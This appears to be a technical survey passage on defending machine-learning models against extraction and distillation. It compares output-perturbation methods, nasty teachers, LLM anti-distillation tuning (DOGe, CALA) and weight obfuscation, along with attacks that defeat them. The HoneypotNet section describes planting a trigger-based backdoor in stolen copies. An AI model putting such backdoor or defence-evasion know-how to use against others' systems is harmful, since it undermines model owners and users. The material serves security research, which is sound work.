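The objective to maximise is Σᵢ cᵢỹᵢ, where c = Gz and each cᵢ measures how far probability placed on class i pushes the copy along z. Because this sum is linear in ỹ and every constraint can be written as linear inequalities, this is a linear programme, which standard methods solve exactly. MAD's objective is not linear because it divides by the length of the gradient.

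In this case, the algorithm adds ε/2 to the probability of the class with the highest value of c, or less if that probability reaches 1 first. It subtracts the same amount from the class with the lowest value, moving on to the next lowest if that class's probability reaches 0. Mazeika and colleagues prove that no other output within the budget pushes the copy further.

The image from the opening example gives a case small enough to work by hand. The stand-in predicts one third for each class, as the copy did there, and the budget is 0.5. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the stand-in's only weights are its three logits. Training on the true output would move them in the direction (0.37, −0.13, −0.23), which is the true output minus the prediction. Let z be the exact opposite of this direction. In this network, c equals z.

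| | Class A | Class B | Class C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True output | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Value c | −0.37 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Output chosen by the greedy algorithm | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Output chosen by MAD | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.35 |

Class C has the highest value and class A the lowest, so the algorithm moves 0.25 of probability from A to C. A still has the highest probability. A small training step on this output makes 27% as much progress in the true direction as an equally scaled step on the true output. The distortion in the opening example left about a third of that progress, despite using a larger budget of 0.7.

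MAD would also move probability to class C, but its mixture takes it from A and B in proportion to their scores. Lowering B wastes part of the budget, because training on the true output would lower B anyway. MAD's output therefore leaves 41% of the progress. It also does slightly worse on its own measure, turning the training direction by 43.5°, compared with 45.5° for the greedy algorithm. Mazeika and colleagues also found that their algorithm beat MAD on both measures in real networks.

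G has a column for each weight, perhaps millions in a real network, so GRAD² avoids building it. The method differentiates once to get the gradient Gᵀỹ, multiplies that by z, and differentiates the product with respect to ỹ to get c. This takes about as much computation as three extra forward passes, regardless of the number of classes.

GRAD² sets every entry of its direction z to 1, so each altered answer pushes all the copy's weights upwards. It does not use the opposite of the true gradient because that direction changes with every query, and distortions of different answers could then cancel out in the copy's weights. In the last layer, an equal rise in all the weights adds the same amount to every logit and leaves the probabilities unchanged, so any harm comes through the earlier layers. In the researchers' tests, such coordinated distortions did more damage than uncoordinated ones.

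They then compared five defences at equal levels of harm to customers, and the table shows the accuracy of the copies. Each "1 point" column allows a defence to lower the protected model's accuracy by one point, and each "L1 0.5" column allows an average L1 distance of 0.5. The attacker copied a CIFAR-10 classifier with related photographs and a bird classifier with unrelated ones. Adaptive Misinformation is a selective method, explained below.

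| Defence | CIFAR-10, 1 point | CIFAR-10, L1 0.5 | Birds, 1 point | Birds, L1 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0% | 91.0% | 58.7% | 58.7% |
| Random wrong class | 90.2% | 90.7% | 46.2% | 42.9% |
| Reverse sigmoid | – | 90.7% | – | 50.3% |
| Adaptive Misinformation | 89.6% | 87.9% | 35.3% | 46.6% |
| MAD | 87.4% | 90.5% | 44.6% | 42.9% |
| GRAD² | 83.6% | 84.5% | 42.1% | 41.7% |

A defence can preserve a classifier's accuracy while making its probability scores useless. Mazeika and colleagues therefore left out the reverse sigmoid defence where the L1 distance between the original and altered scores exceeded 1.

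GRAD² did the most damage on CIFAR-10, but the copy was still 83.6% accurate, compared with 94.0% for the undefended original. With an L1 budget of 0.1, which customers might hardly notice, the copy lost only half a point of accuracy. On the bird dataset, shifting some probability to a random wrong class did nearly as much damage as GRAD² at the same L1 distance. Most of the damage came from noise in the scores, and GRAD²'s choice of direction added about one point.

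### Distorting only unfamiliar inputs

All of these defences distort the answers of honest customers as well. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, tried to confine the damage to attackers. An attacker without the owner's data has to send other inputs, and a classifier is usually less confident about these. Their defence compares the highest score, y_max, with a threshold τ and returns

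y′ = (1 − α) f(x) + α f̂(x), where α = 1/(1 + e^(ν(y_max − τ)))

Here f(x) is the protected model's output, and f̂(x) comes from a second network that gives deliberately wrong answers. Kariyappa and Qureshi set ν to 1,000, which makes the formula switch almost completely from one output to the other near the threshold. The wrong answer's weight drops from more than 99.99% when y_max is one percentage point below the threshold to less than 0.005% when it is one point above.

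The method requires the owner to train the second network with a loss that penalises any probability it gives to the correct class. Kariyappa and Qureshi also trained the protected model on a collection of unrelated images, teaching it to give every class an equal score on them. An owner with a finished model could skip this step and use the model's existing confidence, but would then detect unfamiliar inputs less reliably.

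In the researchers' best-known result, a copy of a classifier for 17 kinds of flower was 14.3% accurate, compared with 63.6% under MAD. Both defences lowered the original classifier's accuracy for customers by about seven points, from 98.2% to about 91%. The researchers also report cases in which the copy's accuracy fell by up to 40% while accuracy for customers fell by less than 0.5%.

They attribute MAD's weaker result to its altered answers still being related to the true ones. A consistently wrong answer still carries information about the right one. When they raised MAD's budget until the defended model's accuracy fell to zero, copies of the digit and flower classifiers still reached about 50% accuracy. The second network's answers are meant to be unrelated to the true ones.

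This defence reduces accuracy for customers with difficult inputs. Given a blurred photograph, the defended model may return a deliberately wrong label where the original would have returned an uncertain but possibly correct one. *Black-Box Dissector* (2021) reports that a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy fell from 91.56% without a defence to 91.23%, 89.10% and 85.14% at three successively higher thresholds.

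In *Protecting DNNs from Theft Using an Ensemble of Diverse Models*, Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2021) made the answers to unfamiliar inputs inconsistent instead of uniformly wrong. They trained several networks together (five, according to Georgia Tech (2021)) to be accurate on the task but to disagree about unrelated images. A secret function assigns each input to one network, so two similar but unfamiliar inputs can get quite different answers, and a copy has no smooth rule to learn. The function has to assign an image to the same network even after it is slightly cropped or rotated, because otherwise an attacker could get every network's answer for that image and average them.

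The ensemble reduced accuracy for customers only slightly, from 94.83% to 94.35% on CIFAR-10. The accuracy of the Knockoff copy fell much further, from 85.39% to 68.50% on CIFAR-10 and from 90.18% to 51.34% on handwritten digits. The ensemble was much less effective against an attack that starts from a few genuine examples and generates variants of them. On clothing images, the accuracy of that attack's copy fell only from 73.28% to 72.34%. The owner must train all the networks together from the start, so the ensemble can't be added to a finished model.

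### A cheaper distortion

Computing cost limits many of these methods. *Isolation and Induction* (2023) names it, together with poor trade-offs, as a general fault of existing defences. Khaled, Dhaouadi and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks*, designed a method for phones and vehicles that needs neither a stand-in nor any training. Their defence, called Deception, combines the reverse sigmoid with the switch from Adaptive Misinformation:

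y′ = N(y − β · S(ν(y_max − τ)) · (S(γ S⁻¹(y)) − ½))

S is the sigmoid function and N rescales the scores so that they sum to one. The owner sets τ equal to β. When the highest score is above τ, the switch is close to 1 and the customer receives the reverse-sigmoid answer. When the highest score is below τ, the switch is close to 0 and the customer receives the true scores.

The formula used by Khaled and colleagues adds noise mainly to confident predictions, although they describe it as adding noise mainly to uncertain ones. The formula makes sense because the reverse sigmoid is most likely to change the top class when no class has a high score, and the switch turns it off in those cases.

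Five defences were tested against the Knockoff attack with up to 50,000 queries. Each defence could reduce accuracy for customers by at most one percentage point and shift the probability scores by an L1 distance of at most 0.9. The table gives the accuracy of the copied models and the average time per CIFAR-10 query.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 copy | House-number copy | Bird copy | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
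| None | 82.0% | 69.1% | 38.9% | 0.10 ms |
| Reverse sigmoid | 80.8% | 48.9% | 16.2% | 0.10 ms |
| Adaptive Misinformation | 80.1% | 41.7% | 11.1% | 0.14 ms |
| MAD | 78.5% | 59.6% | 22.9% | 58.02 ms |
| GRAD² | 78.4% | 56.3% | 18.0% | 4.09 ms |
| Deception | 78.1% | 40.3% | 14.4% | 0.11 ms |

Deception matched or beat the slower methods in these three tests and added almost no time. But the data set mattered more than the choice of defence. On CIFAR-10, every method lowered the copy's accuracy by less than four points, although each could change the scores by nearly half the maximum distance. On the house numbers, the same methods lowered it by between 9 and 29 points.

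The defences also rank differently in different experiments. Kariyappa and Qureshi found Adaptive Misinformation far better than MAD on flower images, whereas Mazeika and colleagues found MAD better on CIFAR-10 when both defences lowered customers' accuracy by one point. Researchers who propose a new method tend to report that it is the best overall. More recently, *D-ADD* (2025) reported better protection than Adaptive Misinformation and the Ensemble of Diverse Models.

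### What the defences assume about the attacker

MAD and GRAD² work only if a distortion calculated for the stand-in also harms the real copy. Orekondy and colleagues found evidence that it does. MAD still turned the copy's training direction when they computed the distortion without access to the copy's weights, though by less at the maximum budget, where the average angle on CIFAR-10 fell from 114.7° to 76.5°. Changing the copy's architecture made little difference to the results.

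GRAD² makes a more demanding requirement, that the owner train its stand-in on the attacker's own queries before answering any of them. Mazeika and colleagues did this for ten passes through the data and found that it made the defence stronger. They assumed that the attacker sends all the queries in one batch. A real service receives queries one at a time, mixed with those of other customers, and has to answer at once, so most owners would know less than the owner in these experiments. The researchers note that an owner who receives queries this way would have to keep retraining the stand-in.

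Most of the methods also do the most damage to an attacker who trains on the scores. In Mazeika and colleagues' tests of GRAD², copies trained on the labels alone started out less accurate but lost less accuracy as the distortion grew. Kariyappa and Qureshi found that labels were less useful than scores to a Knockoff attacker against Adaptive Misinformation, because many of the labels are false. With an attack that generates its own images, labels sometimes gave the better copy. Khaled and colleagues chose three attacks that use the scores, so their results do not show how well Deception works against an attacker who discards the scores.

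Adaptive Misinformation and the Ensemble of Diverse Models also rely on an attacker's inputs looking unusual. Mazeika and colleagues tested this for Adaptive Misinformation by giving the attacker photographs that were either related or unrelated to the classifier's subjects. The defence lowered customers' accuracy by one point in both cases. The attacker's copy of the bird classifier lost 23.4 points with unrelated photographs and 13.5 with related ones. On CIFAR-10, the losses were 2.5 and 1.4 points respectively. An attacker can therefore avoid much of the damage by collecting photographs of the right subjects.

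## Experiments that retrain part of the weights so that the outputs teach badly

An owner can train the distortion into the model's weights instead of calculating it for each answer. The methods below share a two-part training goal, which is to keep the model's answers correct and to make its full output poor training data for a copy.

### Nasty teachers

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Undistillable*, introduced this approach for image classifiers and called the result a nasty teacher. The owner keeps an ordinary trained network A as a fixed reference and trains another network T, usually with the same architecture, to minimise

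cross-entropy(T, true label) − ω τ² KL(T ‖ A)

The cross-entropy term keeps T accurate. The loss subtracts the KL divergence between the two networks' scores, so training drives those scores apart. The weight ω sets the balance between accuracy and divergence. Before comparing the scores, the owner divides all logits by a temperature τ, which flattens the probabilities and makes differences among the unlikely classes more visible.

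T can satisfy both goals by still giving the correct class the highest score while changing the scores of the other classes. An ordinary network's scores usually have one peak, whereas a nasty teacher's have several, so a photograph of a bird may also score highly as a dog. The training hardly changed the network's internal features, and Ma and colleagues concluded that it mainly alters the final layer.

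The main attacker tested has the owner's labelled training images. The copy's loss gives 90% of its weight to matching the protected model's scores and 10% to matching the true labels. On CIFAR-100, an ordinary ResNet-18 network was 77.44% accurate and its nasty version 77.42%. A small network, MobileNetV2, reached 73.11% when it learned from the ordinary version and 3.45% when it learned from the nasty one. Larger copies lost much less accuracy. A copy with the same architecture as the protected model reached 79.03% with the ordinary version and 74.81% with the nasty one. In other tests, the protection reduced accuracy for honest users by more, up to 2.6 percentage points for one network on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

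The 3.45% result overstates the protection. MobileNetV2 reached 69.12% from the true labels alone, so an attacker who saw the copy failing could train on those labels instead and lose only the four points that an unprotected model would have added. An attacker without the training data can't do this. When Ma and colleagues tested a copying method that generates its own images, the nasty teacher lowered the copy's accuracy from 92.49% to 86.15% on CIFAR-10 and from 71.06% to 65.67% on CIFAR-100. The nasty teacher's own accuracy fell by less than one point in both cases.

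### Learning from a nasty teacher anyway

In *Distilling the Undistillable*, Jandial, Khasbage and colleagues (2022) used two attacks to train good copies from nasty teachers. One, High Temperature Composition (HTC), flattens the false peaks in a teacher's outputs. If a nasty teacher gives a photograph of a bird logits of 10 for bird, 8 for dog and 0 for ship, the 8 for dog is a false peak.

| Training target | Bird | Dog | Ship |
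|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 88% | 12% | 0% |
| Temperature 4 | 59% | 36% | 5% |
| Temperature 50 | 36% | 35% | 29% |
| Temperature 50, averaged with the true label | 68% | 17% | 15% |

At temperature 4, a common setting for distillation, the copy falsely learns that birds look far more like dogs than like ships. At temperature 50 this error almost disappears, and mixing in the true label restores the peak for the correct class. The attacker can apply either temperature without the logits, because the logarithms of the returned probabilities differ from them only by a constant, which the softmax cancels.

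The other attack, Sequence of Contrastive Models (SCM), reuses the defence's loss. The attacker trains a network to be accurate but to differ from the nasty teacher, then another to differ from that one, and so on for up to four networks. Each network has different false peaks, so averaging their outputs leaves mainly the similarities between classes that they share. On CIFAR-100, this average had a KL divergence of 5.8 from the ordinary network's scores, compared with 14.6 for the nasty teacher alone.

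The table gives the accuracy of copies made from a ResNet-18. "Labels only" means that the attacker ignored the protected model.

| Data set and copy | Labels only | Ordinary model | Nasty teacher | Nasty, with HTC | Nasty, with SCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | 89.58% | 89.30% | 31.73% | 90.03% | 90.48% |
| CIFAR-100, MobileNetV2 | 68.90% | 72.75% | 3.15% | 71.01% | 71.06% |
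| CIFAR-100, ShuffleNetV2 | 71.43% | 74.43% | 63.67% | 74.04% | 75.23% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, MobileNetV2 | 55.69% | 61.00% | 0.85% | 56.28% | 61.01% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ShuffleNetV2 | 60.30% | 63.45% | 23.78% | 60.46% | 62.09% |

Both attacks beat training on labels alone in every row, and SCM sometimes matched or beat learning from the ordinary model. Jandial and colleagues tried up to 180 combinations of settings for their own attacks but used fixed settings for ordinary distillation, so tuning may explain a little of the gain. They also compared the attacks with Skeptical Student, a 2021 method by Kundu and colleagues that changes the copy's architecture. That method worked well on CIFAR-10, but on Tiny-ImageNet its copies scored lower than those trained on labels alone.

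The attacks do not need true labels. With unlabelled CIFAR-100 images, HTC raised the ShuffleNetV2 copy's accuracy from 64.41% to 74.17%, almost as high as that of a copy trained on the ordinary model's outputs. For an attacker with no images at all, HTC raised the accuracy of a ShuffleNetV2 copy trained on generated CIFAR-10 images from 70.04% to 76.29%. An even simpler attack is to keep only the top class from each output, which a nasty teacher gets right nearly as often as an ordinary network does.

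Jandial and colleagues also proposed a stronger defence, which deploys one of the later networks in the SCM sequence because these have more false peaks. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the accuracy of a ShuffleNetV2 copy from 79.73% to 73.23%. But the protected model's own accuracy fell to 92.99%, compared with 94.28% for the nasty teacher and 95.09% for the original. The copies were trained by ordinary distillation, not HTC or SCM.

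### Training against a simulated attacker

A nasty teacher is trained to give different outputs from an ordinary network, but the training doesn't account for how a copy learns. *Isolation and Induction* adds a model that stands in for the copy during training. It is a borderline case for this section because it trains the protected model from scratch, for 150 passes through the data on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

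The loss has three parts. Ordinary cross-entropy keeps the model accurate on the owner's data. The isolation loss makes training on the model's scores push the stand-in's weights in a different direction than training on the true labels would. MAD has the same aim but changes the model's answers instead of its weights. The induction loss trains the model to return roughly what the stand-in already predicts for unrelated images, so that these answers contain little new information.

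On CIFAR-10, the defence lowered the accuracy of a Knockoff copy from 79.55% to 69.54%, while accuracy for customers fell only from 94.71% to 94.32%. On CIFAR-100, the copy's accuracy fell from 50.89% to 9.71%. But when the attacker kept only the labels, it fell only from 27.44% to 22.01%, and all three rival defences in the test did better. The method also relies on the attacker's images differing from the model's training data. Against an attack that starts from 150 genuine training images, it lowered the accuracy of a copied clothing classifier only from 71.09% to 70.81%.

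*HoneypotNet* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) starts from a trained classifier and doesn't need its training data. It replaces the final classification layer with a "honeypot layer" of the same form, W·f(x) + b, where f(x) is the vector of features that the rest of the network computes. For a network with 512 features and ten classes, this layer has only 5,130 trainable parameters.

Their chief aim is to plant a backdoor in the copy, meaning a hidden rule that makes it predict a chosen class whenever an image contains a certain patch, called the trigger. The difficulty is that the attacker chooses the images, and none of them contains the trigger. HoneypotNet therefore exploits a weakness that image networks have anyway: a single well-chosen pattern can push many different images into the same class. The owner tunes the layer so that a copy inherits a particular weakness of this kind along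 with the ordinary scores. Each of 30 rounds has three steps:

1. A small stand-in trains on the honeypot layer's answers, as an attacker's copy would.
2. The owner adjusts the trigger until it pushes the stand-in towards the chosen class.
3. The owner tunes the honeypot layer to match the original model on normal images and to give the chosen class on images with the trigger.

The owner simulated the attack with 5,000 images from one public collection, and the real attacker sent 30,000 queries from another. The table covers the Knockoff attack, which uses scores, and Black-Box Dissector, which uses only labels. The trigger columns give the share of test images that copies of the defended model assigned to the chosen class when the trigger was added.

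| Data set | Copy from scores, before and after | Trigger success | Copy from labels, before and after | Trigger success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.96% → 82.28% | 59.35% | 76.64% → 74.97% | 78.59% |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.66% → 50.59% | 85.71% | 40.02% → 38.81% | 80.05% |
| Birds | 61.25% → 60.04% | 78.31% | 33.04% → 30.50% | 92.35% |
| Caltech256 (everyday objects) | 73.25% → 69.03% | 79.13% | 50.50% → 47.95% | 78.98% |

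HoneypotNet did little to make copies less accurate. Across five attacks and four data sets, no copy lost more than five points of accuracy, and one slightly improved. The backdoor was much more effective, and discarding the scores did not remove it. It also passed into copies with other architectures, where its success rate on CIFAR-10 ranged from 51.68% to 97.16%. One method for detecting backdoors could not separate triggered images from clean ones, and a method for pruning backdoors away had little effect.

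An owner can use the trigger to test whether a suspect model is a copy. Wang and colleagues suggest treating a model as stolen if it assigns more than, say, 10% of triggered images from other classes to the chosen class. They also propose sabotaging the copy by sending it triggered images. Both uses require the owner to be able to query the copy, so an attacker who runs it privately still has an almost undamaged classifier.

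The evidence on utility is less direct, because Wang and colleagues infer from the copies' high accuracy that the protected model still works well. They also argue that confining the backdoor to the new layer creates no extra security risk for the owner, but customers use that layer too. On CIFAR-10, the protected model became much more vulnerable to the trigger once the patch was larger than 6 by 6 pixels.

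### Tuning a language model's final layer

A service that returns only text hides the scores that a nasty teacher distorts. Li, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *DOGe*, therefore change which words the model is likely to choose while it reasons. They freeze the whole language model except its final layer. At each token they minimise

ordinary training loss − λ m KL(protected model ‖ stand-in)

The ordinary loss trains the model to produce text that agrees with the training answers. The KL term moves the model's token probabilities away from those of a smaller stand-in model. The mask m is 1 for tokens in the reasoning trace and 0 for tokens in the final answer, so the defence does not act directly on the answer. Li and colleagues print a plus sign before λ, but they say the divergence should be maximised, which requires a minus sign.

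The training lasted only 100 steps of 128 examples each. The researchers had the original model write solutions to problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and then tuned the layer on this text. They defended DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B, using a related model with three or four billion parameters as the stand-in. The copies came from different model families. The table shows changes in accuracy, in percentage points, when the DeepSeek model was protected. MATH has harder mathematics problems, ARC has science questions, and CSQA has common-sense questions.

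| Model | GSM8K | MATH | ARC | CSQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected model | +1.5 | +0.8 | −2.4 | −0.1 |
| Copy based on Llama-3.2-1B | −12.9 | −20.8 | −18.9 | −9.0 |
| Copy based on Gemma-3-1B | −22.7 | −20.4 | −31.7 | −39.0 |

With Qwen3-8B as the protected model, the copies lost between 8.4 and 23.1 points, so tuning on mathematics alone also hurt copies on other subjects. A second stand-in changed the results by less than one point.

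It is unclear what these losses are measured against. In the description of the metrics, the baseline is a copy distilled from the undefended model, but in the caption to the results, it is the small model before any distillation. If the caption is right, the figures show that learning from the defended model did harm, but not how much of the usual benefit the attacker lost. Li and colleagues describe the Gemma copy's score on CSQA, which had the largest loss, as about five times worse than the original. Together with the fall of 39 points, that implies a drop from roughly 49% to 10%. Guessing among the five options would give 20%, so the copy probably often failed to give a valid answer at all, which an attacker would notice quickly.

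The defence also makes the reasoning worse for customers who read it, which accuracy does not measure. In a typical successful example, the protected model added expressions of doubt and needless checks. In a failed one, it mixed languages and inserted meaningless words but still reached the correct answer. The researchers had another language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, judge 30 reasoning traces per task, and it classified between 19% and 31% of them as unnatural. They give no rate for the undefended model, so it is unclear how much the defence contributed.

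The balance is delicate as well. At λ = 10⁻⁵ the protection was modest, at 3 × 10⁻⁵ it gave the results above, and at 10⁻⁴ the accuracy of both the protected model and the copy fell almost to zero. The paper includes a theorem stating that the training degrades copies, but it assumes that text which is hard for the stand-ins to learn from is also hard for other models, which is most of what an owner would want proved. DOGe is one of ten defences in an independent benchmark by Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*

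### Adapters and reinforcement learning

In *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tried to protect reasoning traces without spoiling them. Their method, CALA, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small added network, called an adapter, that adjusts the token logits. During training, a stand-in model repeatedly takes a small step that makes it worse at predicting the protected model's text. The adapter learns to shift the protected model's probabilities towards these worsened predictions, mostly at positions where the stand-in is uncertain. Other loss terms keep the probabilities close to the original model's.

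These goals can cancel each other out. If g is the gradient for preserving the text and h the gradient for hindering copies, CALA updates the adapter along g + λh, with

λ = max(0, κ − (g·h)/‖h‖²)

This choice keeps the update's component along h at or above κ. λ shrinks when g already points along h and grows when g opposes it. Without the rule, a copy reached 42.0% on GSM8K instead of 34.2%, while the protected model's accuracy was similar.

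Strengthening the protection still substantially reduced the protected model's own accuracy. Between the mildest and strongest settings tested, its GSM8K score fell 24.6 points, from 89.7% to 65.1%, while the score of a copy based on Llama-3.2-3B fell 21.3 points, from 55.5% to 34.2%. An attacker who discarded the fifth of the traces that were least predictable to the copy's own base model brought the copy back up to 44.6%. In an audit of 50 traces, 36 contained strictly valid reasoning.

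Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Traps and Guards*, retrained language models by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to write answers that earn a high reward. Their reward combines success at the task, closeness to the original model and distance from a small stand-in model. Retraining raised Gemma-3-12B's score on a set of mathematics problems from 63.9% to 64.9%. A smaller Gemma model scored 41.3% before distillation, 49.5% after learning from the original by the best ordinary method, and 16.5% after learning from the retrained version. As with the nasty teacher, an attacker who noticed the failure could go back to the small model from before distillation, and would then be about eight points worse off than with the original teacher, instead of 33.

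The distillation method in these tests also uses the protected model's token probabilities, which a text-only API does not return. Some of the failed copies reached a correct intermediate answer, rechecked it needlessly and changed it to a wrong one. Others repeated the same phrase until the response ended.

Retraining made models less useful to customers mainly in subjects it didn't cover. After Zhan and colleagues retrained Qwen3-8B on mathematics alone, its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 65.5% to 48.2%. Gemma-3-12B's score on the same test hardly changed. An owner would therefore have to check a retrained model on everything customers use it for.

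### Retraining compared with altering each answer

The main practical advantage of retraining is speed. Nasty teachers, HoneypotNet and DOGe produce models of the same size as the originals, so each answer takes no longer. CALA adds an adapter, which slows the model a little. On one processor, a batch of 64 responses took 25.8 seconds without a defence, 31.5 seconds with CALA and 89.2 seconds with antidistillation sampling, which alters the text as the model generates it. Antidistillation sampling also nearly doubled peak memory use, because it runs a stand-in model alongside the protected one. For image classifiers, *Isolation and Induction* found that defences applied to each query took between 2 and 25 times as long as its own defence.

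The owner has to pay for the retraining, and Zhan and colleagues note that reinforcement learning usually takes more computation than the distillation it is meant to prevent. Finding settings that work may take several attempts, and the defence has to be redone for each new version of the model.

Retraining also means the owner doesn't have to identify attackers. Everyone gets outputs from the same weights, so an attacker gains nothing by spreading queries over many accounts or imitating an ordinary customer. But honest customers, including those with permission to distil the model, also get the false peaks, the needless doubts and any loss of accuracy. An owner could run the original model for trusted customers and the retrained one for everyone else, but would then have to decide whom to trust.

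An owner can undo the change by restoring the old weights, which is easy when the defence sits in one layer. Li and colleagues suggest that a service could keep both versions of the final layer and switch between them. CALA makes this easier still by multiplying the adapter's correction by a number between 0 and 1. The owner can lower the number to weaken the defence without retraining, or set it to 0 to recover the original model exactly.

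## Changes to weights and layers that leave the answers the same

Retraining changes a model's outputs to spoil the attacker's training data. An owner more worried about an attacker recovering the weights or the design can instead change the model's weights and layers while keeping its answers the same, or nearly the same. Many different networks compute the same function, so the owner has many to choose from. Honest users lose little or no accuracy, and the main drawback is that the model needs more time and memory to run.

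### Recovering a neuron from the bend it makes

Several of these defences target the attack in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020), which works out a ReLU network's weights from the bends in its output, where neurons switch on or off. Take a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons:

f(x₁, x₂) = 3·ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 1) − 4·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 2)

The attacker sees only the value of f. The attacker moves along a line, compares slopes and finds a bend at the point (0, 1), where the first neuron switches. The slopes in the two input directions are (−4, −4) on one side of the bend and (2, −7) on the other, a difference of (6, −3). The second neuron is on at both sides, so its contribution cancels and the difference comes from the first neuron alone. The first neuron's incoming weights are therefore in the ratio 2 to −1. Its weighted sum plus bias must be zero at the bend,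 so if the weights are 2 and −1, the bias is 1.

The attacker still doesn't know the neuron's scale, but can build an equivalent network without it. The sign does matter, because it determines on which side of the bend the neuron is active. The 2020 attack tried combinations of signs, so its computation grew exponentially with the number of neurons. Later attacks find the signs more efficiently, according to *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

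In deeper layers, a single bend shows only some of a neuron's weights, because neurons that are off in the preceding layer contribute nothing at that point. The attacker therefore collects many bends, groups those that seem to come from the same neuron, and fills in the missing weights. An owner can try to disrupt this by adding bends or making neurons hard to tell apart.

### Parasitic layers

*A Protection against the Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chabanne, Despiegel and Guiga, 2020) proposes adding bends by inserting small networks, called parasitic layers, between the layers of a trained model. Each parasitic layer takes some of a layer's outputs and passes them on almost unchanged.

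The version they tested handles 256 values, arranged in a 16-by-16 square, and has four convolutional layers with 5-by-5 filters. The first three layers have two channels each and the last has one. If every layer keeps the 16-by-16 size, the parasitic network contains 1,792 ReLU units, each of which can add a bend, but only 300 filter weights. It therefore needs little storage and fairly little computation.

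A layer that copies its input perfectly may offer no protection. For example, ReLU(x + 100) − 100 equals x for every x above −100. Its only bend is at −100, and if no real input reaches that value, the attacker won't notice the bend. To prevent this, Chabanne and colleagues train the parasitic network to return its input plus a fixed random pattern, and they keep its biases small or remove them so that it can't shift all the values away from the bends. The resulting network is slightly inaccurate, and its bends cross the original ones.

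They tested the defence on LeNet, a small classifier of handwritten digits. Its accuracy was 98.78% before the change and between 98.50% and 98.70% afterwards. In a second version of LeNet, which rescales values between layers, accuracy was 99.11% before the change and between 96.64% and 99.24% afterwards, depending on where they inserted the parasitic network and how they built it.

Chabanne and colleagues altered 200 digit images just enough to fool the original classifier and counted how many no longer fooled the protected one. The share was between 12% and 39% with one parasitic network, and reached 43% with three. This is weak evidence of protection, because the altered images lay only just across the original's decision boundary, and almost any small change to the model's function would push some of them back. The test shows that the boundary moved, but not that the weights became harder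 to recover, since the researchers did not run the extraction attack against the protected model. Oliynyk and colleagues accordingly list the protection as a claim without an experimental demonstration.

An attacker who recovers the enlarged network, parasitic layers included, still has a working copy of the model, so extra bends only make extraction harder. More efficient methods of finding signs have since made additional neurons less of an obstacle. Chabanne and colleagues also suggest switching between different parasitic networks from one query to the next. That might work better, since the attack compares answers to almost identical inputs and a switch between them would distort the measured slope. But they did not test it, and customers would get slightly different answers to the same question.

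### Neurons with similar weights

The other approach is to make neurons resemble one another. Kurian and Aysu's TraintoDefend (2025) adds a penalty during training for differences between the incoming weights of chosen pairs of neurons. It is therefore not a post-hoc defence, but its failure is instructive for anyone who wants to disguise weights. Kurian and Aysu reasoned that similar neurons would switch on and off together, so each bend would mix the weights of two neurons. Existing attacks failed to extract the protected models within 48 hours.

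Wu and colleagues found that the attacks were instead failing to group bends by neuron. The individual measurements were usable because the penalty covers the weights but not the biases, so neurons with similar weights can still switch at different points. For example, ReLU(x) bends at 0 and ReLU(x − 0.01) bends at 0.01, so an attacker who takes steps of 0.001 meets them one at a time.

The original attack treats two measurements as the same neuron if enough of their weights agree after rescaling. If three matches are enough, (1, 2, 3, 4) and (1, 2, 3, −9) count as one neuron, even though their fourth weights differ greatly. One false match can also link whole groups. Wu and colleagues instead fit a single scaling factor to all the weights, check how much error remains, and apply the same factor to the bias.

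With this change, the attack recovered 100% of first-layer neurons on all six protected networks, up from 0%, with a relative error of at most two parts in ten million. The networks were small, fully connected digit classifiers that returned raw numerical outputs. In that setting, the result shows that a failed attack is poor evidence of a secure model, because the attack may have failed because of one step in the program that the attacker can replace.

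The same applies to rounding the outputs, which hides the tiny differences that the attack measures. Wu and colleagues report that Noman and colleagues recovered models from rounded outputs by measuring slopes over longer distances.

### Neurons that cancel out

*MimosaNet* (Szentannai, Al-Afandi and Horváth, 2019) addresses a different thief, one who already has the weights. The thief may want to alter them slightly so that the owner can't prove theft by comparing the two files, or to continue training the model for a new purpose. Ordinary networks tolerate both, but MimosaNet makes the network so fragile that any change ruins it.

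Suppose the owner adds two neurons that receive identical inputs, so they always have the same activation, a. One has an output weight of +5 and the other −5. Together they contribute 5a − 5a = 0, so the model's answers stay the same. If a thief raises the first output weight by 1%, the pair contributes 5.05a − 5a = 0.05a. The owner can choose incoming weights that make this activation very large. If it is 1,000, the 1% change adds 50 to the next layer's input. The same change to an ordinary neuron with an activation of 2 adds 0.1.

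An exact pair would be easy to spot, so Szentannai and colleagues also split real neurons into parts. One part computes a fraction α of the original activation and the other computes the remaining 1 − α. The method then solves for new output weights that preserve the layer's function. In a toy network with two outputs, random changes of 1% to the weights produced a variance of 6.1 in the first output before the transformation and 476 after it.

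They then protected a digit classifier that was 98.4% accurate and had three hidden layers of 32 neurons. The original lost no more than 0.2% of its accuracy when they added 5% noise to the weights. The protected versions, which had 9 to 72 extra neurons, fell to 10% accuracy, the level of guessing, with less than 1% noise. Their accuracy began to drop when the noise reached about one part in ten million. Further training also reduced their accuracy unless the average weight stayed within about 10⁻⁷ of its starting value.

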